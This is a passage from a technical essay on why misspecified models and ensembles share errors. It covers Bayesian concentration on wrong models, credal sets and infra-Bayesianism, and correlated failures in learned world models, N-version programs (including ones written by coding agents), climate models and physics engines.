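A Bayesian treatment replaces the version space with a probability for each model. The prior gives these probabilities before any data. Each model's posterior probability is its prior probability times the probability of the data under that model, rescaled so that the posterior probabilities sum to one. A model with a prior probability of zero therefore has a posterior probability of zero, whatever the data show.

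Suppose the prior gives equal probability to two decelerations, 8.4 and 9 m/s², and the true value is 8. Each stop gives one measurement, with normal noise that has a standard deviation of 1 m/s². A model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is the average log-probability it loses per observation compared with the true model. Here it is half the squared difference in deceleration, which is 0.08 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. The log of the odds for 8.4 therefore grows by 0.42 per stop on average, and after 20 stops the median odds are about 4,400 to 1. At those odds, the posterior standard deviation is only 0.009 m/s², but the estimate is wrong by 0.4 m/s².

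Berk proved in 1966 that a posterior over a misspecified class concentrates around the models in the prior's support that have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends this result to very large model classes. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) adds results on the shape a posterior takes as data accumulate, for both misspecified and well-specified models.

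The nearest model is nearest on the distribution of the logged data, and it can be wrong outside it. The straight line was the best line for stops between 5 and 15 m/s, but it failed at 20 m/s. The review *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) also points out that the best-fitting parameter can differ from the parameter of interest. For instance, if a model leaves out air resistance, its best-fitting brake force will be too high, and a planner that uses that value at low speed will brake too late.

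Even convergence on the nearest wrong model is not guaranteed. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples where convergence requires more than the usual condition that the prior puts some weight near that model. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes failures even in linear regression and proposes a fix.

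Uehara and Sun also offer a Bayesian algorithm, which samples models from the posterior and so avoids the difficult search for the worst survivor. Its guarantee holds on average over systems drawn from the prior, so it assumes that the real system is one of them. Lin and colleagues take a more practical approach and use a finite set of trained networks as the support of the prior. Without retraining the networks, they weight each one by $\exp(-\beta F)$, where $F$ measures how badly its predictions fit the planner's current value estimates. If all the networks overrate the brakes equally, they get the same $F$ and the weights don't change. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that limited data can't identify the true dynamics, and their algorithm also restrains the policy from moving far from a reference policy, which doesn't depend on the networks being right.

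### Adding a term for misspecification

One reply is to drop realizability and pay for it in the bound. Let $g$ be a surviving model that is within $\varepsilon(x)$ of the truth at $x$. For any other surviving model $f$,

$$|f(x) - f^*(x)| \le |f(x) - g(x)| + |g(x) - f^*(x)| \le w(x) + \varepsilon(x) .$$

The $\alpha$ in MOReL's theorem is such an allowance, and the factor multiplying it shows how quickly a small allowance per step grows over a long horizon. The tolerance for keeping a model in the version space must also stay large enough to include $g$, so the version space can't keep shrinking as data accumulate.

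Finding $\varepsilon(x)$ is difficult. *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on forecasting wind power, adds a bias term to the usual sum of epistemic and aleatoric variance, but describes the term as difficult to quantify in practice. Jiménez and colleagues recommend assessing bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge.

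Held-out data from the same log measure the misfit only where the log has data. In the straight-line example, the largest misfit between 5 and 15 m/s is about 1 metre, while the error at 20 m/s is 5.7 metres. An engineer who knew that stopping distance grows with the square of speed could calculate the right allowance, but would then have no reason to fit a straight line. If nobody knows the form of the error, someone has to choose $\varepsilon(x)$ by judgement, and choosing a generous value for every input reduces the planner's performance throughout.

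### Sets of distributions

Another reply is to change what counts as a hypothesis. In the theory of imprecise probability, a hypothesis can be a credal set, which is a convex set of probability distributions that are not weighted by likelihood. The planner prepares for the worst distribution in the set. For example, a hypothesis might be only that full braking gives between 7.5 and 8.5 m/s², with no assumption about how the value depends on factors such as brake temperature or load. The planner then assumes 7.5 m/s² and brakes 26.7 metres before the line, which is enough for a car that manages 8 m/s².

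Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020, develops this idea into a theory of learning. The learner's hypotheses are such sets, and it uses data to find out which of them hold. It needs a hypothesis that contains the truth, but not one that describes the world completely. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) applies this theory to the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Each option has a credal set, and an imagined adversary picks a distribution from it every round. The learner tries to do as well as the best strategy in this game, a weaker goal than matching the best choice in hindsight.

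Realizability is now easier to satisfy, but it is still required. If worn pads reduce the deceleration to 7 m/s², the car needs 28.6 metres to stop, and the set from 7.5 to 8.5 no longer protects it. A set from 4 to 9 would, but the planner would then brake 50 metres before the line on every road, twice the distance needed at 8 m/s².

The method also requires more computation. Jiménez and colleagues note that sets are harder to work with than single predictions, that the link to standard training is less direct, and that credal sets are not yet established in mainstream machine learning. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) addresses the computational question for bandits. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims an advantage over classical agents in worst-case performance, which is what infra-Bayesian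 agents optimize. That advantage does not show how much performance they give up in ordinary conditions.

An engineer can't get a safe credal set just by taking the range of an ensemble's predictions. If five networks predict decelerations between 8.3 and 8.5 m/s² and the true value is 8, that range is a valid credal set, but it excludes the true value. The set has to be wider than the ensemble's range, and the extra width has to come from information outside the ensemble, such as how far brake pads can wear before a mechanic must replace them.

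## Where do shared errors in learned world models come from?

Every member of an ensemble could be wrong in the same way because of something the members have in common: their data, their inputs, the design of the network, the training objective and often part of the network itself. An engineer needs to know these possible causes to judge how much wider than the ensemble's range a safe set has to be. Collecting more logs of the same kind removes few of these errors, but logs of a new kind can remove some of them. Hand-written simulators have their own causes of shared error, such as omitted physics.

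### Outcomes missing from the log

The members often disagree where there are no data, so the penalty works as intended. The danger is greater when the log contains the beginning of a situation but only some of its endings, because every member then has plenty of examples and fits them the same way.

Collisions are rare in recorded traffic, so most recordings of a dangerous situation end with someone braking or swerving in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports that existing driving models tend to reproduce these safe endings instead of following the motion in the scene. A planner may then rate a dangerous trajectory as highly as a cautious one. According to *ReSim* (2025), public driving datasets record mostly expert drivers, so models have few examples of what follows a bad manoeuvre.

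Resampling the log doesn't help if an outcome is missing from it. Suppose the log holds 1,000 near-collisions and none ended in a crash. No bootstrap resample will contain a crash, so all five members will predict a crash probability close to zero. If one had ended in a crash, each resample would include it with a probability of about 63 per cent. Some members would then usually learn from it while others wouldn't, so their predictions could differ.

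The right data can correct this error. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* adds videos of real accidents to routine driving data, and *ReSim* adds simulated trips in which a program picks the steering angle and speed at random. More routine driving data would not help, because it would only add trips that end safely.

A model's bias can also make outcomes look worse than they are. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) compared 512 driving trajectories with a world model's predictions for the same actions and found that the model overestimated how often the car would crash or leave the road. An ensemble whose members shared this bias would make a planner too cautious.

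### A variable that no member observes

Because the log left out rain, every ensemble member predicted a dry-road stopping distance for every hard stop. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) treats the uncertainty caused by such omissions as a separate kind, which an ordinary ensemble doesn't measure.

Two different models can fit every trip in such a log. In one, a hard stop from 20 m/s always takes 25 metres. In the other, it takes 25 metres on a dry road and 50 on a wet one, and drivers never brake hard in the wet. The two models give different values to a plan that brakes hard in all weather. An ordinary ensemble contains only models of the first kind. The Delphic method trains several models that include a hidden variable and still reproduce the log, and it penalises actions whose value varies among them.

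More such trips can't show which of the two explanations is right, but a rain sensor could. Hard stops at random times in all weather could too, since some of them would take 50 metres.

Standard benchmarks can also leave out variables. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) points out that the usual observations of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, lack one of its velocities. The MOReL experiments added it, and Benechehab and colleagues give this as one possible reason why published Hopper scores differ. Other tasks are partially observed by design. In *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), for example, a robot has to avoid moving obstacles with the help of a lidar.

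### How networks extrapolate

Many world models use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. As Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, explain, such a network divides its inputs into regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each one:

$$f(x) = W_i x + b_i \quad \text{for } x \text{ in region } i .$$

The outermost regions extend indefinitely, so the network continues in a straight line far enough from the data, whatever the true curve does.

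Suppose five networks learn the stopping distance $v^2/16$ from accurate logs between 5 and 15 m/s. Each network's last straight piece joins two points on the true curve, starting at 12.5, 13, 13.5, 14 or 14.5 m/s and ending at 15 m/s. Extended to 30 m/s, these pieces predict stopping distances between 39.8 and 41.7 metres, but the car needs 56.3. If it brakes 41.7 metres before a stop line, it crosses the line at about 15 m/s (55 km/h). All five predictions are too low because the true curve bends upwards and the extensions don't. More logs from the same range would shorten the last piece, but the prediction would only approach 42.2 metres.

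Rocha and colleagues fitted $x^2$ with networks of twelve hidden units to measure the effect of extra data inside the training range. Going from 5 to 150 training points cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, mainly because the networks placed their bends better, as the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. In a separate test on an oscillating curve, ensembles were confidently wrong on distant inputs, even though a model of the right form could have worked out the answer from the training data for 56.3 per cent of them.

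*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) describes a different pattern, in which predictions often approach a constant as inputs move away from the training data. This constant is often close to the single value that minimizes average loss on the training data. Under squared error, that value is the average of the training outcomes. For logs with speeds spread evenly between 5 and 15 m/s, the average stopping distance is 6.8 metres. Five networks that revert to this average on an unfamiliar road would all predict that distance. A network can't follow both patterns on the same input, but either one can give every member the same error.

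Gradient descent, the usual training method, has a preference of its own, which *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) derives for linear models. Suppose one input is the weight of a trailer in tonnes, and no logged car towed one. The input is zero in every example, so training never changes its coefficient, which stays at its random starting value. If the starting values have a standard deviation of $\alpha$ metres per tonne, the members' predictions for a one-tonne trailer also have a standard deviation of $\alpha$. In general, the variance of the predictions at an input $x$ is

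$$\alpha^2 \left\| P_N x \right\|^2 ,$$

where $P_N x$ is the part of $x$ that lies in directions the data never cover.

If a one-tonne trailer really adds 10 metres and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the members disagree by about 0.1 metres and share an error of about 10 metres. With $\alpha = 10$, the disagreement would be as large as the error, but only by coincidence, because $\alpha$ is a training setting that doesn't depend on the effect of trailers. A few logged trips with trailers would correct the coefficient in every member.

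### The training objective

Most world models learn to predict one step ahead, but planners use them to predict many steps ahead. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that rare large errors have little effect on a one-step objective but can grow when the model runs on its own output. On Hopper data from a random policy, one of their single models explained 99.9 per cent of the variance one step ahead but only 50 per cent ten steps ahead.

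*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested the effect of the training objective more directly by rebuilding a world model of a four-legged robot. Some copies were trained on one-step targets and others on their own rollouts, with the same architecture and data. On held-out recordings, the one-step copies' error over 368 steps was 5.9 times that of the rollout-trained copies, and it was larger on all ten recordings. Every member of an ensemble of one-step models would have this weakness, although the members might still drift in different directions. The result comes from one robot and one small dataset.

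An objective can also spoil the members' noise estimates. The same model has a follow-up, RWM-U, which uses an ensemble of five and penalises their disagreement. Singh found that its code draws a sample from each member's predicted distribution and squares the distance to the recorded outcome $y$. With predicted mean $\mu$, predicted standard deviation $\sigma$ and a standard normal draw $\varepsilon$, the expected loss is

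$$\mathbb E\left[(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon - y)^2\right] = (\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2 .$$

Any positive noise estimate $\sigma$ raises the loss, so training pushes every member's $\sigma$ towards zero, however noisy the system is. On artificial data with known noise, the estimates were 22 times too small. With a likelihood loss, which rewards accurate noise estimates, they came within 2 per cent of the true level on average. RWM-U doesn't use these estimates in its penalty, but MOPO's penalty is made up entirely of them, so it would nearly vanish. More data wouldn't fix the problem without a different loss, because the minimum would still be at $\sigma = 0$.

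Members can also share a wrong assumption about the form of the outcome. Benechehab and colleagues note that the usual networks treat the components of the next state as independent given the current state and action. If the state stores an angle as its sine and cosine, drawing them separately can produce a pair that matches no angle, and retraining with another random seed doesn't change this.

### One encoder under all members

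World models that work from camera images usually use a network called the encoder to compress each image into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and make their predictions there. Training several encoders takes a lot of computation, so many ensembles consist of several small predictors that share one encoder. If the encoder turns a wet road and a dry road into nearly the same latent state, every predictor has to give nearly the same answer for both. Whether the road is wet then acts as a hidden variable, even though the camera recorded it. Giving the predictors more data won't help while the encoder stays fixed.

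Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five separately initialised predictors that used the same frozen copy of DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder. The test applied different actions to a simulated running robot and compared their effects on its speed five steps later with the effects in the model. A simple readout explained about 39 per cent of the variance in these effects from the latent states of the real outcomes, but at most about 6 per cent from the predicted latent states. All five predictors shrank the effects of the actions towards zero.

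Near the behaviour of a trained policy, disagreement among the five predictors ranked their errors fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Under random actions the correlation was 0.03, so disagreement carried almost no information about the error. The experiment can't show how much of this is due to the shared encoder, because the predictors also share their architecture and training data.

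RWM-U shares most of the predictor too. Singh found that each member shares 89 per cent of its parameters with all the others. When the released model predicted one step ahead, its error was 8.3 times the disagreement among its members. Training complete networks separately roughly halved the ratio of error to disagreement after 100 steps, but the disagreement was still too small. The separate networks also had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, which may account for part of the improvement. Even in the released model, disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, and its main flaw was that it underestimated their size.

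The error that separate training runs share can be measured when the true outcomes are available. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, took released image-based world models and continued training each one three times with different random seeds. They then ran the planner's candidate plans in a simulator and compared the three versions' errors on the best candidates. The correlation between two versions' errors was between 0.72 and 1. If the correlation is 0.8, the formula for the variance of an average makes three members equivalent to about 1.15 independent ones.

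Versions from different training recipes shared less of their error in all six combinations of model and task. On one task, the unshared part of two versions' error rose from 9 to 32 per cent. All versions started from the same released weights, so models trained from scratch might share less of their error.

### Imagined rollouts that drift back to familiar states

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied long rollouts in the kind of latent model used by Dreamer, a family of programs that learn to act from images by practising in imagined rollouts. The experiments covered two versions of the model, one with continuous latent states and one with categorical latent states, and four simulated tasks: Cartpole Swingup, Cheetah Run, Hopper Hop and Walker Run. Each task had five training runs of a million steps, each with a different random seed.

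For each run, Berger and colleagues trained an ensemble of five extra networks on the latent states of that run's single world model. Each network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The rollouts follow the world model's own transition network, and the extra networks are used only to measure disagreement.

From each run, Berger and colleagues picked the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. They used the model to predict 50 steps from each state, ten times, with the trained policy choosing the actions. They then replayed these actions in the task's own simulator, which served as the real environment, and measured how far the predicted body positions were from the true ones. They obtained the predicted positions with a decoder they had trained to translate latent states into physical ones.

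The error grew along the imagined rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar states. It started high in the rollouts from unfamiliar states but soon fell to the same low level, while the predicted and true positions moved further apart.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the model's transitions pull a rollout back towards latent states that are common in the training data. For example, a car's imagined skid would turn into an ordinary stop within a few steps, and the five networks would agree on every step. As evidence for the pull, they projected the latent states onto two dimensions, drew the typical movement at each point, and saw that rollouts from unfamiliar states joined the main paths of movement. They caution that this analysis is qualitative and its results are not definitive.

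By contrast, an ensemble that predicts physical state variables, such as joint angles and speeds, produced an unstable rollout from an unfamiliar state on a similar running robot. The error grew and the ensemble's members disagreed strongly, so a disagreement penalty could have caught that rollout. The evidence for this ensemble comes from one task.

The latent models also predicted too much reward. Berger and colleagues used each run's model to generate imagined rollouts from 1,000 random starting states, and subtracted the real reward from the predicted reward at every step. The predictions were accurate when real observations corrected the latent state at each step. Without those corrections, the models systematically overestimated the reward and therefore the return, which is the total reward over the rollout. The paper plots the excess at each step but doesn't give a single figure for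 it. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar regions of the latent space coincide with successful behaviour, so the model predicts reward that the real robot would not earn when a rollout drifts towards them.

Disagreement may have fallen partly because the unfamiliar states were chosen for their unusually high disagreement, and such states tend to lead to states with less. That can't explain why disagreement stayed low from familiar starts as the error grew. The five networks may even have been accurate at each step, because they had plenty of data for familiar latent states. The error was in the latent state, which no longer matched the real robot.

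A related problem arises in RWM-U, which feeds the members' average prediction back to all of them after every step, so even after 100 steps their disagreement reflects only the latest step. Singh found that 4.6 per cent of the true values then lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68 per cent for a calibrated normal distribution. When each member continued from its own predictions, the share rose to 33 per cent. Berger and colleagues averaged their results over the five training runs rather than using them as an ensemble, so it is still unknown whether separately trained Dreamer models would drift to the same states.

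Vakalis found partial support for the drift in the five predictors on DINOv2. Their imagined states moved towards the training data but did not show the full pattern that the study had defined in advance as evidence of an attractor. Berger and colleagues suspect that the drift comes from how these latent models represent states, and doubt that better uncertainty estimates alone can remove it. More data from familiar behaviour would probably not help either, since the drift leads towards the states that already have the most data.

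## How independent are the errors of separately written programs and simulators?

A backup unit protects against a broken component, but not against a mistake in software that both units run. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996 as flight V88, was lost to such a mistake. It carried two inertial reference units to track its movement and orientation, one as a backup for the other, and both ran the same software, carried over from Ariane 4. One calculation converted a value that depended on horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the value exceeded this limit and both units shut down, as their specification required after any software error. The rocket veered off course 37 seconds into the flight and broke up, at a loss of more than $370 million. The inquiry board criticised a design approach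 that had guarded mainly against random failures.

N-version programming is meant to protect against such mistakes. Several teams each write a program to the same specification, without contact. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The usual argument for this method assumes that the versions fail independently. Under that assumption, if each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

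### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their output with that of a reference program.

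The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

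About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if all three are on a line. More than one student forgot the case of 180 degrees. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another because the rest of their code differed, but the first program failed every time the second did. Each shared fault in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities, so these faults were not a product of one university's teaching.

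### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen, and several of his former students blamed the result on careless development. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the test. In their own experiment with six versions, they removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

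Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, wrote that they found no evidence that this experiment had tested for independence. Counting identical faults doesn't settle the question, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that their versions failed on only 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, compared with 27 per cent in one of the critics' experiments, though they conceded that its test inputs may have been unusually hard. Their best evidence came from a separate NASA-led project, which produced 20 versions using a process close to the one the critics recommended. The failures were again not independent, and one of the critics took part in the analysis.

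Voting still helped, as groups of three versions from the original experiment failed on about 0.004 per cent of inputs, some 18 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the figure would have been about 0.0001 per cent. Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations based on independence can overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the method is useless. They also limited their conclusion to the program they had tested, whose versions were at most about a thousand lines long.

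Experiments can refute independence much more easily than they can confirm it. If two programs each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in a trillion runs, which is far more runs than anyone can test. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must be extremely reliable.

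### Why teams that never meet fail together

One explanation that Knight and Leveson considered is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, whoever works on it. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already developed a mathematical model of such coincident errors. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a version from a randomly chosen team fails on input $x$. Later work calls this the difficulty of the input. Because the teams work separately, two versions fail independently on any given input, so both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. A system in use meets many different inputs, and averaging over a random input $X$ gives

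$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb E\left[\theta(X)^2\right] = \left(\mathbb E[\theta(X)]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X)) .$$

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be the square of the average difficulty. Variation in difficulty between inputs raises that probability by the variance, which is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. When one version fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail as well, even though the teams never communicated.

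Suppose 1 per cent of inputs have a difficulty of 0.5 and the rest have a difficulty of 0.0001. A single version then fails with probability

$$0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0051 .$$

If two versions failed independently, they would fail together with probability $0.0051^2 \approx 0.000026$. The true probability is about 96 times as high, at $0.01 \times 0.5^2 = 0.0025$ plus a negligible amount for the easy inputs. If one version has failed, the other has a 49 per cent chance of failing too.

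A majority vote among three such versions lowers the overall failure rate only from 0.0051 to 0.0050, because on a hard input the majority fails with probability 0.5, just as each version does. If the versions failed independently, the vote would lower the rate to 0.00008. If the hard inputs had a difficulty of 0.6, the majority would fail on 65 per cent of them, and the vote would be worse than a single version. Eckhardt and Lee therefore give a condition under which several versions are better than one.

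A planner that avoids disagreement is better protected than one that follows a majority. With five versions and a difficulty of 0.5, all five fail together on only 3 per cent of the hard inputs. On most of the others, some versions are right and some are wrong, so their answers differ. This protection disappears as difficulty approaches 1. At 0.95, all five versions fail on 77 per cent of the hard inputs, and if they all give the same wrong answer, the planner has no disagreement to avoid.

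### When different methods can do better

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions from different development methods. The methods might differ in programming language, for instance, or in the algorithms they prescribe. An input can then have one difficulty for method A and another for method B, and

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb E[\theta_A(X)]\, \mathbb E[\theta_B(X)] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A(X), \theta_B(X)) .$$

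The covariance, unlike the variance, can be negative. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case.

In the example, suppose that each method has its own 1 per cent of hard inputs and the two sets don't overlap. The probability of a joint failure falls to about 0.000001, some 26 times lower than independence predicts. If half of each method's hard inputs are also hard for the other, the probability is 0.00125, 48 times higher than independence predicts. Joint failures are therefore as rare as independence predicts only if the methods share almost none of their hard inputs.

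### Programs written by language models

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to make 69 attempts at the original specification. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of the 48 made no mistakes on a million inputs. Yet two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently.

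Most of the failing versions shared a mistake in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so it needs the smallest circle that contains them. Many versions instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is too large if the points form an obtuse triangle. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and with several agents. In 146 pairs of versions written in different languages, both versions failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

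Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, which they consider strong evidence that the method is useful in practice. The vote failed at least once in 5,452 groups, but no group failed on more than 419 inputs. Eighteen versions had between 100 and 1,000 failures each. If these 18 failed on roughly the same 419 inputs, the vote would fail in every group that contained at least two of them, which is 5,406 groups, close to the 5,452 observed. The vote therefore seems to have removed almost all the individual failures, including those of one version that failed more than 10,000 times, but not the failures caused by the shared mistake.

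In a mailing-list discussion of software written by language models, Thomas (2026, *N-version programming moves the goal posts*) recalls the explanation that people with similar training make similar oversights, and suspects that language models may do the same. If so, programs from one model should fail together more often than programs from different models. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*) tested this with twelve models, five programming languages and 224 contest problems. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If one program fails 4 of 10 tests and another fails 5, chance alone would give an average of $4 \times 5 / 10 = 2$ shared failures. On average, 65.9 per cent of pairs had significantly more shared failures than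 expected by chance. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, the figure was 71.8 per cent.

Programs written by the same model shared more errors than programs written by different models. A majority vote among five programs achieved 24 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when one model wrote all five, and 44 per cent when a mixture of models wrote them. Changing the programming language helped less than mixing models, and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution made almost no difference. The most reliable pair of models solved 97 per cent of the problems by majority vote, but the better of the two solved 98 per cent alone.

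Part of the overlap may come from variation in test difficulty rather than from training. The comparison with chance treats all the ordinary tests for a problem as equally difficult, but by Eckhardt and Lee's formula, variation in difficulty is enough to produce extra shared failures. That variation doesn't explain why programs from the same model overlap more than programs from different models. This gap fits Littlewood and Miller's version of the formula, in which the inputs that are hard vary somewhat from model to model.

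Programs can also share a mistake without failing on the same tests. On one problem, Nogueira and colleagues found 16 different patterns of failure among 34 partly correct programs. Yet most of the programs made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its values were arranged.

Pairing a human-written program with a machine-written one comes closer to the difference in methods that Littlewood and Miller had in mind. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) compares programs from 14 language models with submissions to an online programming contest from before such models were widespread. It calculates how much less often a system of two programs fails than a single program, if the system fails only when both programs do. If the programs each failed on one input in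 10,000 and their failures were independent, the system would fail 10,000 times less often. On one task, the factor at that failure rate was 168 for two human-written programs, about 3,340 for two machine-written ones and about 6,340 for one of each. In some of the pools for this task, mixed pairs did better than independent programs would, so the covariance was negative.

Results on individual tests show why. On each of 3,725 of the task's 5,000 tests, about 43 per cent of the human programs failed, compared with only about 2.5 per cent of the programs from commercial models. On a second task, which asks for the prime factors of factorials, nearly all the tests were hard for the language models but not for the humans, possibly because the models got the output format wrong. On a third task, mixed pairs were again the best, with a factor of 407 at a failure rate of one in 100,000, but two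 independent programs would have achieved a factor of 100,000. Almeida and colleagues warn that a single remaining fault can dominate the estimates at very low failure rates, so the largest factors are unreliable.

### Climate models with common ancestors

Scientific simulators are often less separate than the versions in these experiments, because their developers are free to copy from one another. A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid and calculates what flows between the cells. Clouds and thunderstorms are smaller than the cells, so the model represents them with approximate formulas called parameterizations. Research groups maintain dozens of these models, and many studies use the spread of their projections as a measure of uncertainty.

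In 2013, Reto Knutti and colleagues grouped climate models into a family tree by how similar their simulated temperatures and rainfall were. Models that shared code were close together on the tree, and most new models resembled their predecessors. In a 2019 review, Gab Abramowitz and colleagues noted that research groups share literature, ideas, parameterizations, evaluation data, and sometimes whole sections of code. Models with different names can therefore have similar biases or even be near-copies.

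In 2023, Peter Kuma and colleagues traced the code ancestry of 167 models, focusing on the atmosphere, and identified 12 main families. Models in the same family often responded to warming in similar ways. If eight of the twenty models in an ensemble belong to one family, a simple average counts that family's errors eight times. Kuma and colleagues proposed weights that correct for this, but no weighting can remove an error that all the families share.

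Comparing climate models with observations has exposed some errors that most of the models share. In the central and eastern Pacific, the main band of tropical rain lies north of the equator for most of the year. Many models produce a second band south of the equator that is much too strong. This error, called the double intertropical convergence zone, has persisted through three generations of the international model comparison, with only a slight improvement in the latest. Climate scientists can detect it because satellites and rain gauges measure today's rainfall. They have no measurements of rainfall in 2080, so they can't check the models' projections for shared errors in this way.

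### What physics engines have in common

Robotics engineers often plan and train in a physics engine, a general-purpose simulator of moving objects such as MuJoCo, Bullet or ODE. Different teams wrote these engines, but for ordinary objects they start from much the same idealised mechanics. The objects are rigid, so they never bend or flatten, and they touch at a small number of points. For each point, let $g$ be the gap between the objects, $N$ the force that pushes them apart and $T$ the friction force. The textbook conditions are

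$$g \ge 0, \qquad N \ge 0, \qquad gN = 0, \qquad |T| \le \mu N .$$

The objects can't overlap, they can push but not pull, and they push only when they touch. Friction between them follows Coulomb's law, in which $\mu$ is a constant for each pair of materials. Once the objects slide, friction equals $\mu N$ at any speed and for any area of contact.

The engines differ mainly in how they solve these conditions. MuJoCo, for instance, replaces the strict rule against overlap with a soft one that lets objects sink into each other slightly. Comparing engines can reveal errors that come from one solver, and a policy trained across several engines is less likely to depend on such errors. But if all the engines use rigid bodies and Coulomb friction, their agreement is not evidence that these assumptions suit the task.

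A real tyre's grip on a wet road falls as speed rises, because the tread has less time to push the water aside. Suppose an engineer sets $\mu$ in four engines from stops at 10 m/s on a wet road, where the car slows by 5 m/s². Under Coulomb's law, the deceleration is the same at every speed, so the four engines agree almost perfectly that a stop from 20 m/s takes about 40 metres. If the real tyres average only 4 m/s² from that speed, the car needs 50 metres, and a car that starts braking 40 metres before a line crosses it at about 9 m/s, or 32 km/h. For this reason, engineers who simulate vehicles usually add a separate tyre model and fit it to measurements of real tyres.

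## Does randomizing a simulator's parameters cover its errors?

According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), domain randomization is meant to train a policy on copies of a simulator so varied that the real world falls within their range. A broad range can cover a wrong value for a setting, but if the simulator's equations leave out an effect, every copy shares that error.

### From a parameter distribution to a policy

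Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, gave an early demonstration on a real robot. An arm with seven joints had to push a puck to a target on a table, and its policy trained only in the MuJoCo physics engine. Peng and colleagues chose a range for each of 95 parameters, which together define a distribution $\rho$ over parameter sets $\mu$. Each training episode starts with a random draw of $\mu$. The policy $\pi$ then acts in the resulting simulator, and the learning algorithm adjusts it to raise its average return over all draws:

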